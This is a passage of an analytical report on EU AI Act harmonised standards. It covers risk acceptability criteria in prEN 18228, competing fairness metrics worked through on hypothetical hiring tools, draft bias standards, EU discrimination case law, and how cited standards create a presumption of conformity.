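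Next, the provider analyzes the risks. It describes the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, and estimates each risk. It then compares the estimates with its criteria. The draft has a separate clause on testing, including tests in real-world conditions.

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider reduces risks first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards such as human review, and last by giving information and training to the organisations that use the system. After checking that these measures work, it evaluates the remaining risks, first individually and then overall. It reviews the whole process before the system goes on sale, and the information it collects afterwards may lead it to return to an earlier step.

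The draft requires the criteria to be objective but, according to its scope, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". JTC 21 was still revising the scope in early 2026. ETUC reported in February that the committee had finalised the text in December and sent it to the Commission, and that a new scope was awaiting approval. A Slovenian summary on the iTeh Standards page still gives the older scope, which covered effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society, and included methods for determining whether a set of measures would lead to an acceptable level of risk. The new scope covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention such methods.

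Criteria can be objective in the sense that the provider writes them down in advance and an inspector can check the system against them. "No more than 1% of applicants wrongly rejected" and "no more than 10%" are both objective in this sense. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and Annex D, about a page long, covers such evidence for acceptability criteria. Data could show how often human recruiters reject qualified people, or how a lost interview affects a person's income, but they cannot show how many lost interviews are too many.

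Providers must also take the state of the art into account, which the draft equates with generally accepted good practice in technology. This requirement should rule out a tool that performs far worse than its competitors, but it offers less protection against a fault that all the tools share. If every hiring tool on the market marks down foreign diplomas, a provider might present the resulting error rate as normal for the industry.

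The checklist for citing AI standards raises a further difficulty. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. prEN 18228 has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, and sets no acceptable level of risk. The Commission can hardly reject it for prescribing a process, since Article 9 requires a risk management system. But the reviewers will have to decide whether letting providers set their own limits leaves room for arbitrary choices.

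### The model from medical devices

Much of the draft comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The introduction refers to established principles of product safety, and the definition of the risk management file cites EN ISO 14971:2019 as its source. Other definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 63, written for committees that draft medical device standards. The clauses also follow largely the same order as in ISO 14971, from management responsibilities to monitoring products in use. The sentence about acceptable levels is in ISO 14971 too, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers".

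JTC 21 had good reasons to borrow the method in ISO 14971. Device makers have used it for more than twenty years, and many AI systems are themselves medical devices, so their makers can build on procedures they already have. However, ISO 14971 can leave out acceptable levels of risk partly because other standards set some of them. Standards for electrical medical equipment, for instance, limit how much current may leak into a patient. No comparable standard limits how many qualified people a hiring tool may reject.

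Outside checks differ too. An independent body examines most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale, while the AI Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

The draft also omits ISO 14971's heading on benefit-risk analysis. Under that clause, a device maker whose residual risk exceeds its criteria may still accept that risk if the medical benefits outweigh it. With a heart valve, the patient who bears the risk is usually the one who needs the device. With a hiring tool, the employer saves time while the rejected applicant bears the error, so weighing one against the other would be harder to justify. Omitting the heading is therefore sensible, but a provider may still consider the employer's savings when deciding how strict to make its criteria.

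### One hiring tool and two caps

Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through a screening tool, and 5,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority. The tool wrongly rejects 300 of the minority applicants (6%) and 665 of the other 95,000 (0.7%). In total, it wrongly rejects 965 people, or 0.965% of all applicants.

The tool passes if the provider's criterion allows it to wrongly reject at most 1% of applicants overall, but fails if the criterion is at most 2% of any group, because the minority's rate is three times that limit. Both criteria are objective in the draft's sense and are applied to the same data.

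The overall cap gives small groups little protection. If a minority makes up a share s of the applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects a proportion m of the minority and a proportion r of everyone else, the overall rate is

s × m + (1 − s) × r.

A 1% cap on the overall error rate allows higher error rates for smaller groups. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and the tool wrongly rejects 0.7% of everyone else, it can wrongly reject up to 6.7% of the minority and still meet the cap. If it made no mistakes about anyone else, it could wrongly reject 20% of the minority, or 1,000 of 5,000 people.

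A cap for each group can also increase the total number of wrongful rejections. Suppose a second tool wrongly rejects 1.2% of every group, or 60 minority applicants and 1,140 others. It meets the 2% group cap but fails the 1% overall cap. Compared with the first tool, it would wrongly reject 240 fewer minority applicants but 475 more of everyone else, for a net increase of 235. Someone who wants as few wrongful rejections as possible would prefer the first tool, while someone who thinks no group should carry a far heavier burden than the others would prefer the second. Testing the tools cannot show which of these views is right.

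A comparison with human recruiters would not settle the question either. If recruiters wrongly reject 2% of every group, the first tool cuts the total number of applicants wrongly rejected from 2,000 to 965 but triples the number of minority applicants among them, from 100 to 300.

Under prEN 18228, the provider chooses the cap. An employer can refuse to buy the tool, but the applicants have no such option. A note to the draft's definition of consultation describes it as useful for considering different views when defining acceptability criteria. Another definition allows charities, advocacy groups and others to represent the people affected. But definitions and their notes impose no duty, so any obligation to consult would have to come from the clauses on setting criteria. Under the definition of interference, a provider can consider people's perceptions, but these do not determine whether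 an interference has occurred.

Discrimination law applies whatever cap the provider has set, so a court could find the first tool unlawful even though it met the 1% criterion. But a court usually acts only after someone who was rejected suspects discrimination and sues.

### Whether interference with rights comes in degrees

Gornet and the law scholar Winston Maxwell argue that interference with rights cannot be graded like physical harm. Doctors can rank burns by depth and area, and engineers can estimate how often a heater will cause them. Whether someone has violated a right is a legal question, which a court decides case by case after hearing the other side's justification. Wrongly denying a job applicant an interview may be discrimination at one company and a lawful mistake at another, even if the applicant's loss is the same.

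Another problem with adding up interferences is that each applicant has a separate right to equal treatment. The 1% cap allows 965 wrongful rejections because the tool does not wrongly reject the other 99,035 applicants. Safety engineers reason this way when they compare accident rates, but someone rejected because of a foreign diploma gains nothing from the tool's accuracy with others.

The draft's definitions make grading even harder. They measure severity by possible consequences, but they count interference with a right as harm even if it has no consequences. It is therefore unclear how severe secret surveillance would be if it never affected the person watched. The earlier text of prEN 18228, as reproduced in the October 2025 draft of prEN 18286, included a note listing factors for grading harm to rights, such as the number of people affected, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether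 children are at risk. The May 2026 definition no longer has that note, although JTC 21 may have moved the factors to another part of the standard.

Defenders of a risk-based approach can reply that courts and legislatures already weigh rights. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit a right if it respects the essence of the right, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) sets out steps for applying this test to the Commission's own proposals. Officials gather evidence on necessity and proportionality, including through consultation, and check whether a less intrusive measure is available.

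The AI Act also assumes that organisations can assess effects on rights before any court is involved. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines which methods should guide these assessments and sets out key elements for a model template.

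The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which allow interference under certain conditions. Courts consider probability even for absolute rights. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not extradite someone who faces a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, so judges have to decide how likely the treatment is. In later cases the court refused to weigh that risk against the danger the person might pose to the public. A standard could therefore have providers assess how probable an interference with an absolute right is, but should not let them offset that risk with benefits.

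The reply shows that interference with rights can be assessed by degree and, for most rights, weighed against other aims. It gives less support to a numerical cap, because a proportionality test would require a tool's maker to consider alternatives. The first hiring tool passes the 1% cap whether or not its maker could easily improve it. But if retraining it on a wider range of diplomas would cut the minority's rate from 6% to 2% at little cost, the extra 200 wrongful rejections would be unnecessary, and under a proportionality test the maker could not justify them by citing the overall rate of 0.965%.

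A legislature that limits a right answers to voters and courts and has to pursue an aim in the general interest, whereas a provider weighs other people's rights against the usefulness of a product it wants to sell. The provider's assessment can still have value despite this conflict of interest, but someone else must be able to check its reasoning. A standard could help by requiring the provider to record, for each right at stake, which less harmful designs it considered and why it rejected them.

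JTC 21 has put its main guidance on these questions in Annex C, which covers differences in how the law protects rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. The annex is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, so a provider could ignore its advice on rights and still conform to the standard by meeting the numbered clauses.

### After the enquiry

SFS, the Finnish standards body, accepted comments on these clauses from 10 May to 9 July 2026. In September, after the European enquiry had closed, DIN replaced an English-only edition of the draft with a bilingual one. It is unclear how comments on the bilingual edition could affect the European vote.

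Neither the iTeh Standards catalogue nor Portail Qualité lists a result for that vote. If the draft passes and skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will deal with the comments in the next version, which JTC 21 is to start preparing immediately after publication. Objections to the missing acceptable levels or to the status of Annex C would have to wait for that version. Until then, providers would set their caps under the first version.

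## Fairness and unwanted bias

The hiring example compared an overall cap on wrongful rejections with a cap for each group. Researchers have proposed many other measures of whether a system treats groups fairly, and a system that does well on one often has to do badly on another. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for certain biases and take appropriate measures against them. But neither the Act nor the Digital Omnibus specifies how to measure bias, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026). That leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and whoever interprets discrimination law.

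### Bias, fairness and discrimination

SC 42's general document on bias is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021). It defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Every classifier is biased in this sense, since a loan model that treated all applicants alike could not tell good credit risks from bad ones.

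Statistical bias is a consistent numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. The report takes this definition from an ISO standard on the strength of fine ceramics. Anyone who can measure the true value can check for this kind of bias. Examples are a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight and a test that scores every applicant five points too low.

Unwanted bias is bias that the system's objectives do not call for, so whether a bias is unwanted depends on what somebody wants the system to do. In one of the report's examples, a self-driving car's software keeps mistaking mailboxes for fire hydrants. This statistical bias does no harm as long as the car avoids both equally.

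The report uses fairness to describe outcomes and their effect on society. A fair outcome respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Applying this definition requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide which beliefs count and which discrimination is unjust. For a long time, for example, established beliefs included the view that women were unsuited to most professions.

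The main EU anti-discrimination directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, though not all of these in every area of life.

A system can have one of these faults without the others. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics, without statistical bias. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the exemption that had allowed this. Conversely, many people would think a hiring tool unfair if it favoured applicants from wealthy families, but the directives do not protect socio-economic status. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Rizou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 comparison that found that only 10 of the 27 member states had some protection of this kind in their national law.

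### Four metrics and one hiring tool

Suppose a tool shortlists job applicants from two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. These shares, 0.5 and 0.2, are the groups' base rates.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
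| Unqualified and shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |

A fairness metric turns these counts into a rate and compares it across the groups. Four metrics are especially common.

| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants shortlisted | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 20% |
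| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The share above, and also the share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% |
| Predictive parity | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The tool satisfies equality of opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds, so its vendor could truthfully advertise it as fair even though a critic could truthfully call it unfair.

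### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic, so better engineering would not necessarily resolve it. For each group, let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate (the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects), FPR the false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists), and PPV the positive predictive value (the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified).

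As shares of the whole group, the true positives are p × (1 − FNR) and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the false positives must also equal TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. In the hiring example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the false positive rate has to be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If the base rates differ, a tool with equal PPV and FNR across groups cannot also have equal false positive rates, unless it never shortlists anyone unqualified.

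Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The tool shortlists a share of each group equal to p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the shortlisted shares match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. Qualified applicants would then be no more likely to be shortlisted than unqualified ones.

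A well-known dispute in the United States concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only about 24% of white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while the developer was defending predictive parity. The program could not satisfy both measures because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

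### Who gains and who loses

The hiring tool's maker could meet equalized odds by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%. The tool would then shortlist 160 unqualified applicants from group B alongside the 160 qualified ones. Unqualified applicants would have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, but the employer would hold 120 more interviews without finding another qualified person. Interviewers might also come to expect less of anyone shortlisted from group B, which would hurt the qualified applicants.

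Choosing a metric sensibly requires knowing whom each error hurts. A false positive benefits the applicant in hiring but harms an innocent person in fraud detection, where the original rates would place innocent people in group A under suspicion four times as often as those in group B.

Demographic parity burdens different applicants. If a flawless tool must fill 700 places with 350 people from each group, it has to turn away 150 qualified applicants from group A and shortlist 150 unqualified applicants from group B. This seems hard to defend if the records of who is qualified are correct. But those records may come from managers' past ratings, and if the managers underrated group B, its true base rate is higher than 0.2. The other three metrics rely on the ratings, so they carry the managers' error over to the next applicants. Demographic parity does not use the ratings, which protects group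 B from that error but also overrides any real difference between the groups.

Roy and colleagues tried several fairness metrics on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, women were about 36% as likely as men to earn that much. A classifier built for equality of opportunity identified most high earners of both sexes, but still predicted a high income for far fewer women than men. A classifier built for demographic parity predicted a high income for almost equal shares, 25.9% of women and 27.9% of men, partly because it made more false positives for women.

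A third version used conditional demographic parity, which here compares women and men within the same occupation. It predicted a high income for 24% of women and 28% of men. Among women, it did so for 86% of those in the top 5% of capital gains and 22% of the rest. None of the three metrics measures that gap, because none takes wealth into account. The records concern incomes rather than decisions on jobs or loans, so the experiment is better evidence of how the metrics behave than of how much anyone would lose.

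### The two international documents

TR 24027 catalogues metrics, with headings for equalized odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). It has no heading for predictive parity, which the developer relied on for its defence in the COMPAS dispute. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) counts 23 types of bias defined in the report. TR 24027 warns that reducing one kind of bias can increase another and mentions analysing the trade-offs between criteria, but as a technical report it contains no requirements.

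Even the report's examples involve value choices. It illustrates a positive effect of bias with developers who make a hiring system favour one gender to compensate for that gender's past underrepresentation in the profession. EU law allows such measures only within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed for a male candidate's individual circumstances to be considered. A developer who programmed a fixed preference based on the report's example could break the law.

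The final draft of the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to set tolerances for correctness before it evaluates the system and to justify its acceptance criteria in writing. The organisation must then compare results across groups, including groups at risk from unwanted bias, "using appropriate metrics". It chooses the metrics itself, records its reasons and decides whether the differences between groups are acceptable.

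Suppose two companies test the hiring tool and allow a difference of up to five percentage points between groups. One compares predictive values, finds 80% in both groups and passes the tool. The other compares false positive rates, finds 20% in one group and 5% in the other, and fails it. Both companies can conform to the specification if they document their reasons.

The specification's techniques for reducing bias can also conflict with its testing clause. One technique trains a model alongside a second model, called an adversary, until the adversary can no longer predict people's group from the first model's predictions. Predictions that reveal nothing about group membership satisfy demographic parity. Another example combines accuracy with "average impact ratios", and an impact ratio normally compares the shares of each group that a system selects. The testing clause compares how often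 results are correct for each group. If base rates differ between groups, a company that uses these techniques may worsen the differences it has to test for. The techniques are optional, and the specification has no rule for choosing among them.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, conclude that the current documents avoid the disagreement over what bias is and how to reduce it. That is true of the choice of metric, but TS 12791 also has a useful disclosure rule. Where correctness differs between groups, the organisation must inform the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision. Those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied, but the clause does not prevent a release if they are not.

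SC 42 may become more specific about bias in healthcare. ISO/IEC's proposal *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* (December 2025) covers how health services should deal with bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems.

### The European draft and its scope

JTC 21 is writing prEN 18283 to set requirements on bias for the AI Act. In its 2023 standardisation request, the Commission called for procedures to address biases and "potential for proxy discrimination", as Davis and Schmidt report. Proxy discrimination happens when a system relies on a neutral-looking feature, such as a postcode, that is closely linked to a protected one, such as ethnic origin.

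JTC 21 keeps its projects confidential while they are in progress, according to ETUC. The draft's main headings nevertheless appear in slides from its working group's convenor, Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. In the version of 25 June 2025, the clauses were:

- how bias appears in AI systems and datasets (clause 6)
- examples of bias (7)
- requirements for managing bias, including links to risk and quality management (8)
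- assessment of bias, including measures of bias (9)
- methods to reduce bias in raw data and in annotations (10)
- methods to reduce the impact of such bias (11).

Davenport added "help welcomed" next to "Measures of bias", so the drafters were still looking for help with the clause where the conflict between metrics is most likely to arise. None of the headings refers to an acceptable level of bias.

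These headings may have changed, since JTC 21 was consulting on a later working draft in spring 2026. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) gives November 2026 as the date of an English draft for comment, but DIN already listed that date in May, so it may only be a plan.

The drafters left out the use of sensitive personal data to test for bias. A provider can hardly test for ethnic bias without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10(5) of the Act, as it stood in 2025, allowed providers to process such data under strict conditions when necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport explained that the working group was not standardising this paragraph because it permits the processing rather than requiring it, and because the committee did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".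 TS 12791, meanwhile, requires organisations to label records by at-risk group for testing if the group can be identified from the available data.

The scope published by DIN covers bias in data, bias that results from an algorithm's design, and bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.

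This wording has an engineering reason. Every classifier treats some cases differently from others, so the drafters need a way to tell which differences to remove, and a written specification gives an assessor something definite to test against. TR 24027 also defines unwanted bias by reference to a system's objectives.

The people who suffer from a bias do not write the specification. Suppose an employer and its vendor specify that a hiring tool should prefer applicants without a career break in the past five years. The tool would mark down many women who stopped work to care for children. Since the companies asked for this preference, the resulting bias would not be unwanted "according to their specification". Article 10 still covers the bias if it is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The word "and" causes a further problem, because a bias that the vendor wants to remove but the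 employer wants to keep may not count as unwanted.

The damage may be limited. The scope "includes" this kind of bias, so it can cover other kinds too, and it refers to the context of the AI Act. A scope also imposes no duties, so the definitions and requirements in the draft will matter more. The drafters could remove the doubt by treating every bias that Article 10 covers as unwanted, regardless of the specification.

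### What a court has to decide

EU law distinguishes two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Intent is not required. A claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then prove there was none.

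A metric can help show a particular disadvantage, but the Court of Justice has not set a fixed threshold for how large a gap must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years' service. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court did not find this gap considerable on its face, but held that a smaller gap could also be evidence if it persisted over a long period. A single test before a product goes on sale cannot show whether a gap will persist.

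The judges also have to decide whom to compare. If they compare all applicants in the hiring example, the tool shortlists 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If they compare only qualified applicants, it shortlists 80% of each. The employer would argue for the second comparison. A claimant could reply that the employer's idea of "qualified" itself puts group B at a disadvantage. This is the same disagreement as the one between demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but a court can hear evidence about what the job involves.

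No metric can establish whether a gap between groups is justified. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme, which affected many more women than men. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary. By the same reasoning, a hospital's requirement for a medical degree may be lawful for surgeons but unlawful for porters, even if it produces the same gap between groups in both jobs.

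A court can sometimes find discrimination without statistics. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors had said publicly that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin because customers objected. The Court found that such a statement amounted to direct discrimination, even without an identified victim.

A metric can therefore provide evidence for a court's assessment but cannot replace it. Citation of prEN 18283 would not change this, because the presumption of conformity would apply only to the AI Act.

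### Measuring bias without setting a limit

A standard could still be useful if it only specified what providers must measure. One provider can now report predictive parity and another demographic parity, so an employer cannot compare their tools. If prEN 18283 required both to publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group, anyone could calculate all four metrics, and JTC 21 would not have to choose one or set a limit. This would also avoid part of the dilemma that Davis and Schmidt describe, in which a standard is either too vague to guide providers or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

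*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for lacking specific metrics and sketches a standard framework for measuring fairness. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The standard's method begins with a questionnaire on the risks of bias from a system's components, data and models, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

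Courts and regulators could use such figures too. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European discrimination law depends too much on context for software to apply it, but they proposed a common statistic, based on conditional demographic parity, as a starting point for judges and developers. National equality bodies would also benefit. Equinet's guide for these bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), covers how to look for bias in the performance measures that providers document.

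Publishing the counts would still leave some value choices, such as which groups to count. Rates for small groups are also unstable. In a group of 20 qualified applicants, one more rejection moves the rate by five percentage points. The counts also leave out people who never applied because an advertisement put them off. Providers may tune their systems to whatever figure buyers look at first, which is one reason TS 12791 suggests using several metrics together.

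The counts also would not settle how much bias is too much. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists as a pressing open question what evidence would show sufficient efforts to detect and correct bias. Without a limit, the provider would still be the first to decide whether a 15-point gap is acceptable, as it is for other risks under prEN 18228. But a rejected applicant's lawyer would have the figures for each group and could ask where the records of who was "qualified" came from.

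## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The clauses on risk, oversight and bias are not binding by themselves. A vendor can test its hiring tool using its own method instead of prEN 18228. But under EU law, a vendor that follows a cited standard gains an advantage in dealing with the authorities that supervise it. This gives the drafters' choices a force that ordinary advice lacks. The advantage comes from a method of product regulation that dates from 1985.

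### The New Approach

Until then, the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing the technical details into directives, which national governments had to approve unanimously. Negotiations on a single type of product could last ten years, and the resulting directive might be out of date before it applied.

On 7 May 1985 the Council, where the governments vote, adopted a resolution on a "new approach". Under it, the legislature would set only the essential requirements for a product, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications. The specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to them met the essential requirements. A manufacturer who chose another method would have to prove that its product was safe.

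EU law forbids toys for children under three to have parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The European toy standard, EN 71-1, tests for this with a cylinder 31.7 mm wide, into which no part may fit completely. The width involves a value choice, since a wider cylinder would protect a few more children and rule out more toys. But any parent or inspector can repeat the test and get the same answer. The AI Act uses the same division of labour between law and standards for fundamental rights, but nobody has yet devised a comparable test for them.

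Regulation 1025/2012 now sets out the procedure for all such laws. The Commission puts a draft standardisation request to a committee of member states, which can block it. A standards body that receives the request has one month to say whether it accepts. The Commission checks the finished standard and, if it satisfies the law, must publish the reference without delay. Each product law grants the presumption of conformity, not the regulation.

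### Two requests for one law

The European Commission's first AI request, C(2023)3215, came more than a year before the Act was published. CEN and CENELEC therefore started from a proposal that Parliament and the Council were still rewriting. The Commission announced in its 2024 standardisation programme that it would revise the request, and the 2025 version refers to the final Act. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists EN 18286 under both requests, as M/593 and M/613.

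A standardisation request is a public authority's main opportunity to instruct the drafters before they begin. The Commission set no minimum accuracy or maximum risk in either version of its request, so it left JTC 21 with the questions that the legislature had not settled.

### Assessment and citation

Independent consultants check the drafts against the request, but the Commission does its substantive review only after publication. According to the European Commission, every cited standard must come with an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The reviewers can use this annex.

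The reviewers assess whether the standard satisfies the law's requirements. If the law allows several answers, they can object that a clause is too vague to apply, but they have no mandate to replace the drafters' answer with one they prefer. They can recommend citing the standard, refusing to cite it, or citing it with a restriction that excludes certain clauses from the presumption of conformity.

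The Commission cites standards in the Official Journal through short implementing decisions. In July, the European Commission (2026) adopted one for digital product passports, which are electronic records that accompany goods. It has two articles and an annex that lists the number and title of each standard. The Journal does not print the text of the standards. Each standard's number includes the year of the edition, so a revised edition needs a new citation before it has the same effect.

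### What the presumption changes

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

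Suppose the Commission cites prEN 18228, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, investigates the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 6% of minority applicants. If the vendor ignored the standard, it has to persuade the authority that its own procedure meets Article 9. If it followed the standard, it can present its risk management file, and the authority then has to find the fault, which requires staff, access to the tool and data on the applicants.

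The authority can still win by showing that the vendor skipped part of the standard, or that the tool breaches the Act even though the vendor followed every clause. Article 82 also lets it order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A description published by the European Ombudsman therefore overstates the effect of cited standards by calling manufacturers who rely on them "automatically deemed compliant".

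The authority could also rely on the phrase "to the extent that", because the scope of prEN 18228 excludes acceptable risk levels. Its lawyer could argue that the standard does not cover this part of Article 9, so the presumption protects the vendor's procedure but not its 1% cap. The vendor would reply that it set criteria, as the standard requires. The annex that matches clauses to articles could settle the point if its drafters say plainly whether the standard covers the level of risk.

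### Ignoring the standard

Under Annex IV of the Act, a firm that does not use harmonised standards must describe in detail in its technical documentation how it meets the requirements of Section 2, and list any other standards it applied. Under Article 17, its quality management system must set out how it will ensure compliance wherever it does not apply harmonised standards in full.

An inspector is likely to compare the firm's method with the standard, because the standard is the one method that the Commission has already reviewed, even though the Act does not require the firm to prove that its method is as good. The firm also pays for its own legal and technical analysis, while its competitors share the cost of theirs, so a small company may gain little from being free to ignore a standard.

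For some systems, a provider that does not follow the standard must also undergo an outside examination. Article 43 sets the conformity assessment procedure for each type of system. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation. Under the other procedure, a notified body, which is an independent assessor authorised by a member state, examines both.

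| Example | Provider applies standards for all the requirements | Provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | Internal control |
| Remote face recognition (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or notified body, as the provider chooses | Notified body |
| AI in a product whose own law allows self-assessment to those who apply harmonised standards | Self-assessment remains available | Self-assessment is not available |

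The standard therefore affects only the burden of proof for the hiring tool, but with face recognition it can remove the need for an outside examiner. A provider that relies on a restricted clause still needs a notified body for that part, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex, an online edition of EU legislation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

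The same arrangement discourages companies from departing from the standard, even to improve on it. A face recognition company that replaces one clause with a better method of its own has applied the standard only in part, so it loses the right to assess itself. Where the standard lets companies choose their own limits, a company that follows every clause can set a limit and then certify that it has met it.

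The Digital Omnibus rewrote the rule for regulated products in Article 43(3). The new text in the Official Journal of the European Union confirms that a manufacturer need not go to a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk AI system. But if the product law allows self-assessment only when harmonised standards are applied, the manufacturer must also have applied AI standards, or common specifications, for all the requirements of Section 2. One missing standard could therefore prevent self-assessment, so manufacturers have a reason to want the standards finished quickly.

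### EN 18286, the first citation

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, after it passed its second vote, according to Digital Policy Alert. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard with effect from 14 October, according to the same record. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

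The standard supports Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. The list includes:

- a strategy for complying with the Act
- procedures for design, testing and data management
- the risk management system under Article 9
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents
- communication with authorities, customers and others
- record-keeping, resources and a statement of who is accountable for what.

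EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, in any sector. According to a BSI slide (2026), two older management standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI, don't cover the Article 17 duties to report serious incidents and to communicate with authorities and notified bodies. Both are duties to people outside the company, and the older standards were written for companies that wanted to run themselves well.

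ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, took part from the start and pressed for clear requirements. CEN-CENELEC's notice about ANEC's work, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. A management standard may not provide these safeguards, because a vendor could keep excellent records, report every serious incident and still choose the 1% cap that burdens the minority.

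The Omnibus also changed Article 17. Providers must now apply it in proportion to their size, a change aimed especially at small and mid-sized companies, but they must still maintain the degree of rigour needed to comply with the Act. An applicant loses as much when wrongly rejected by a ten-person company as by a multinational. In this case, the legislature openly made the trade-off between cost and protection instead of leaving it to a committee.

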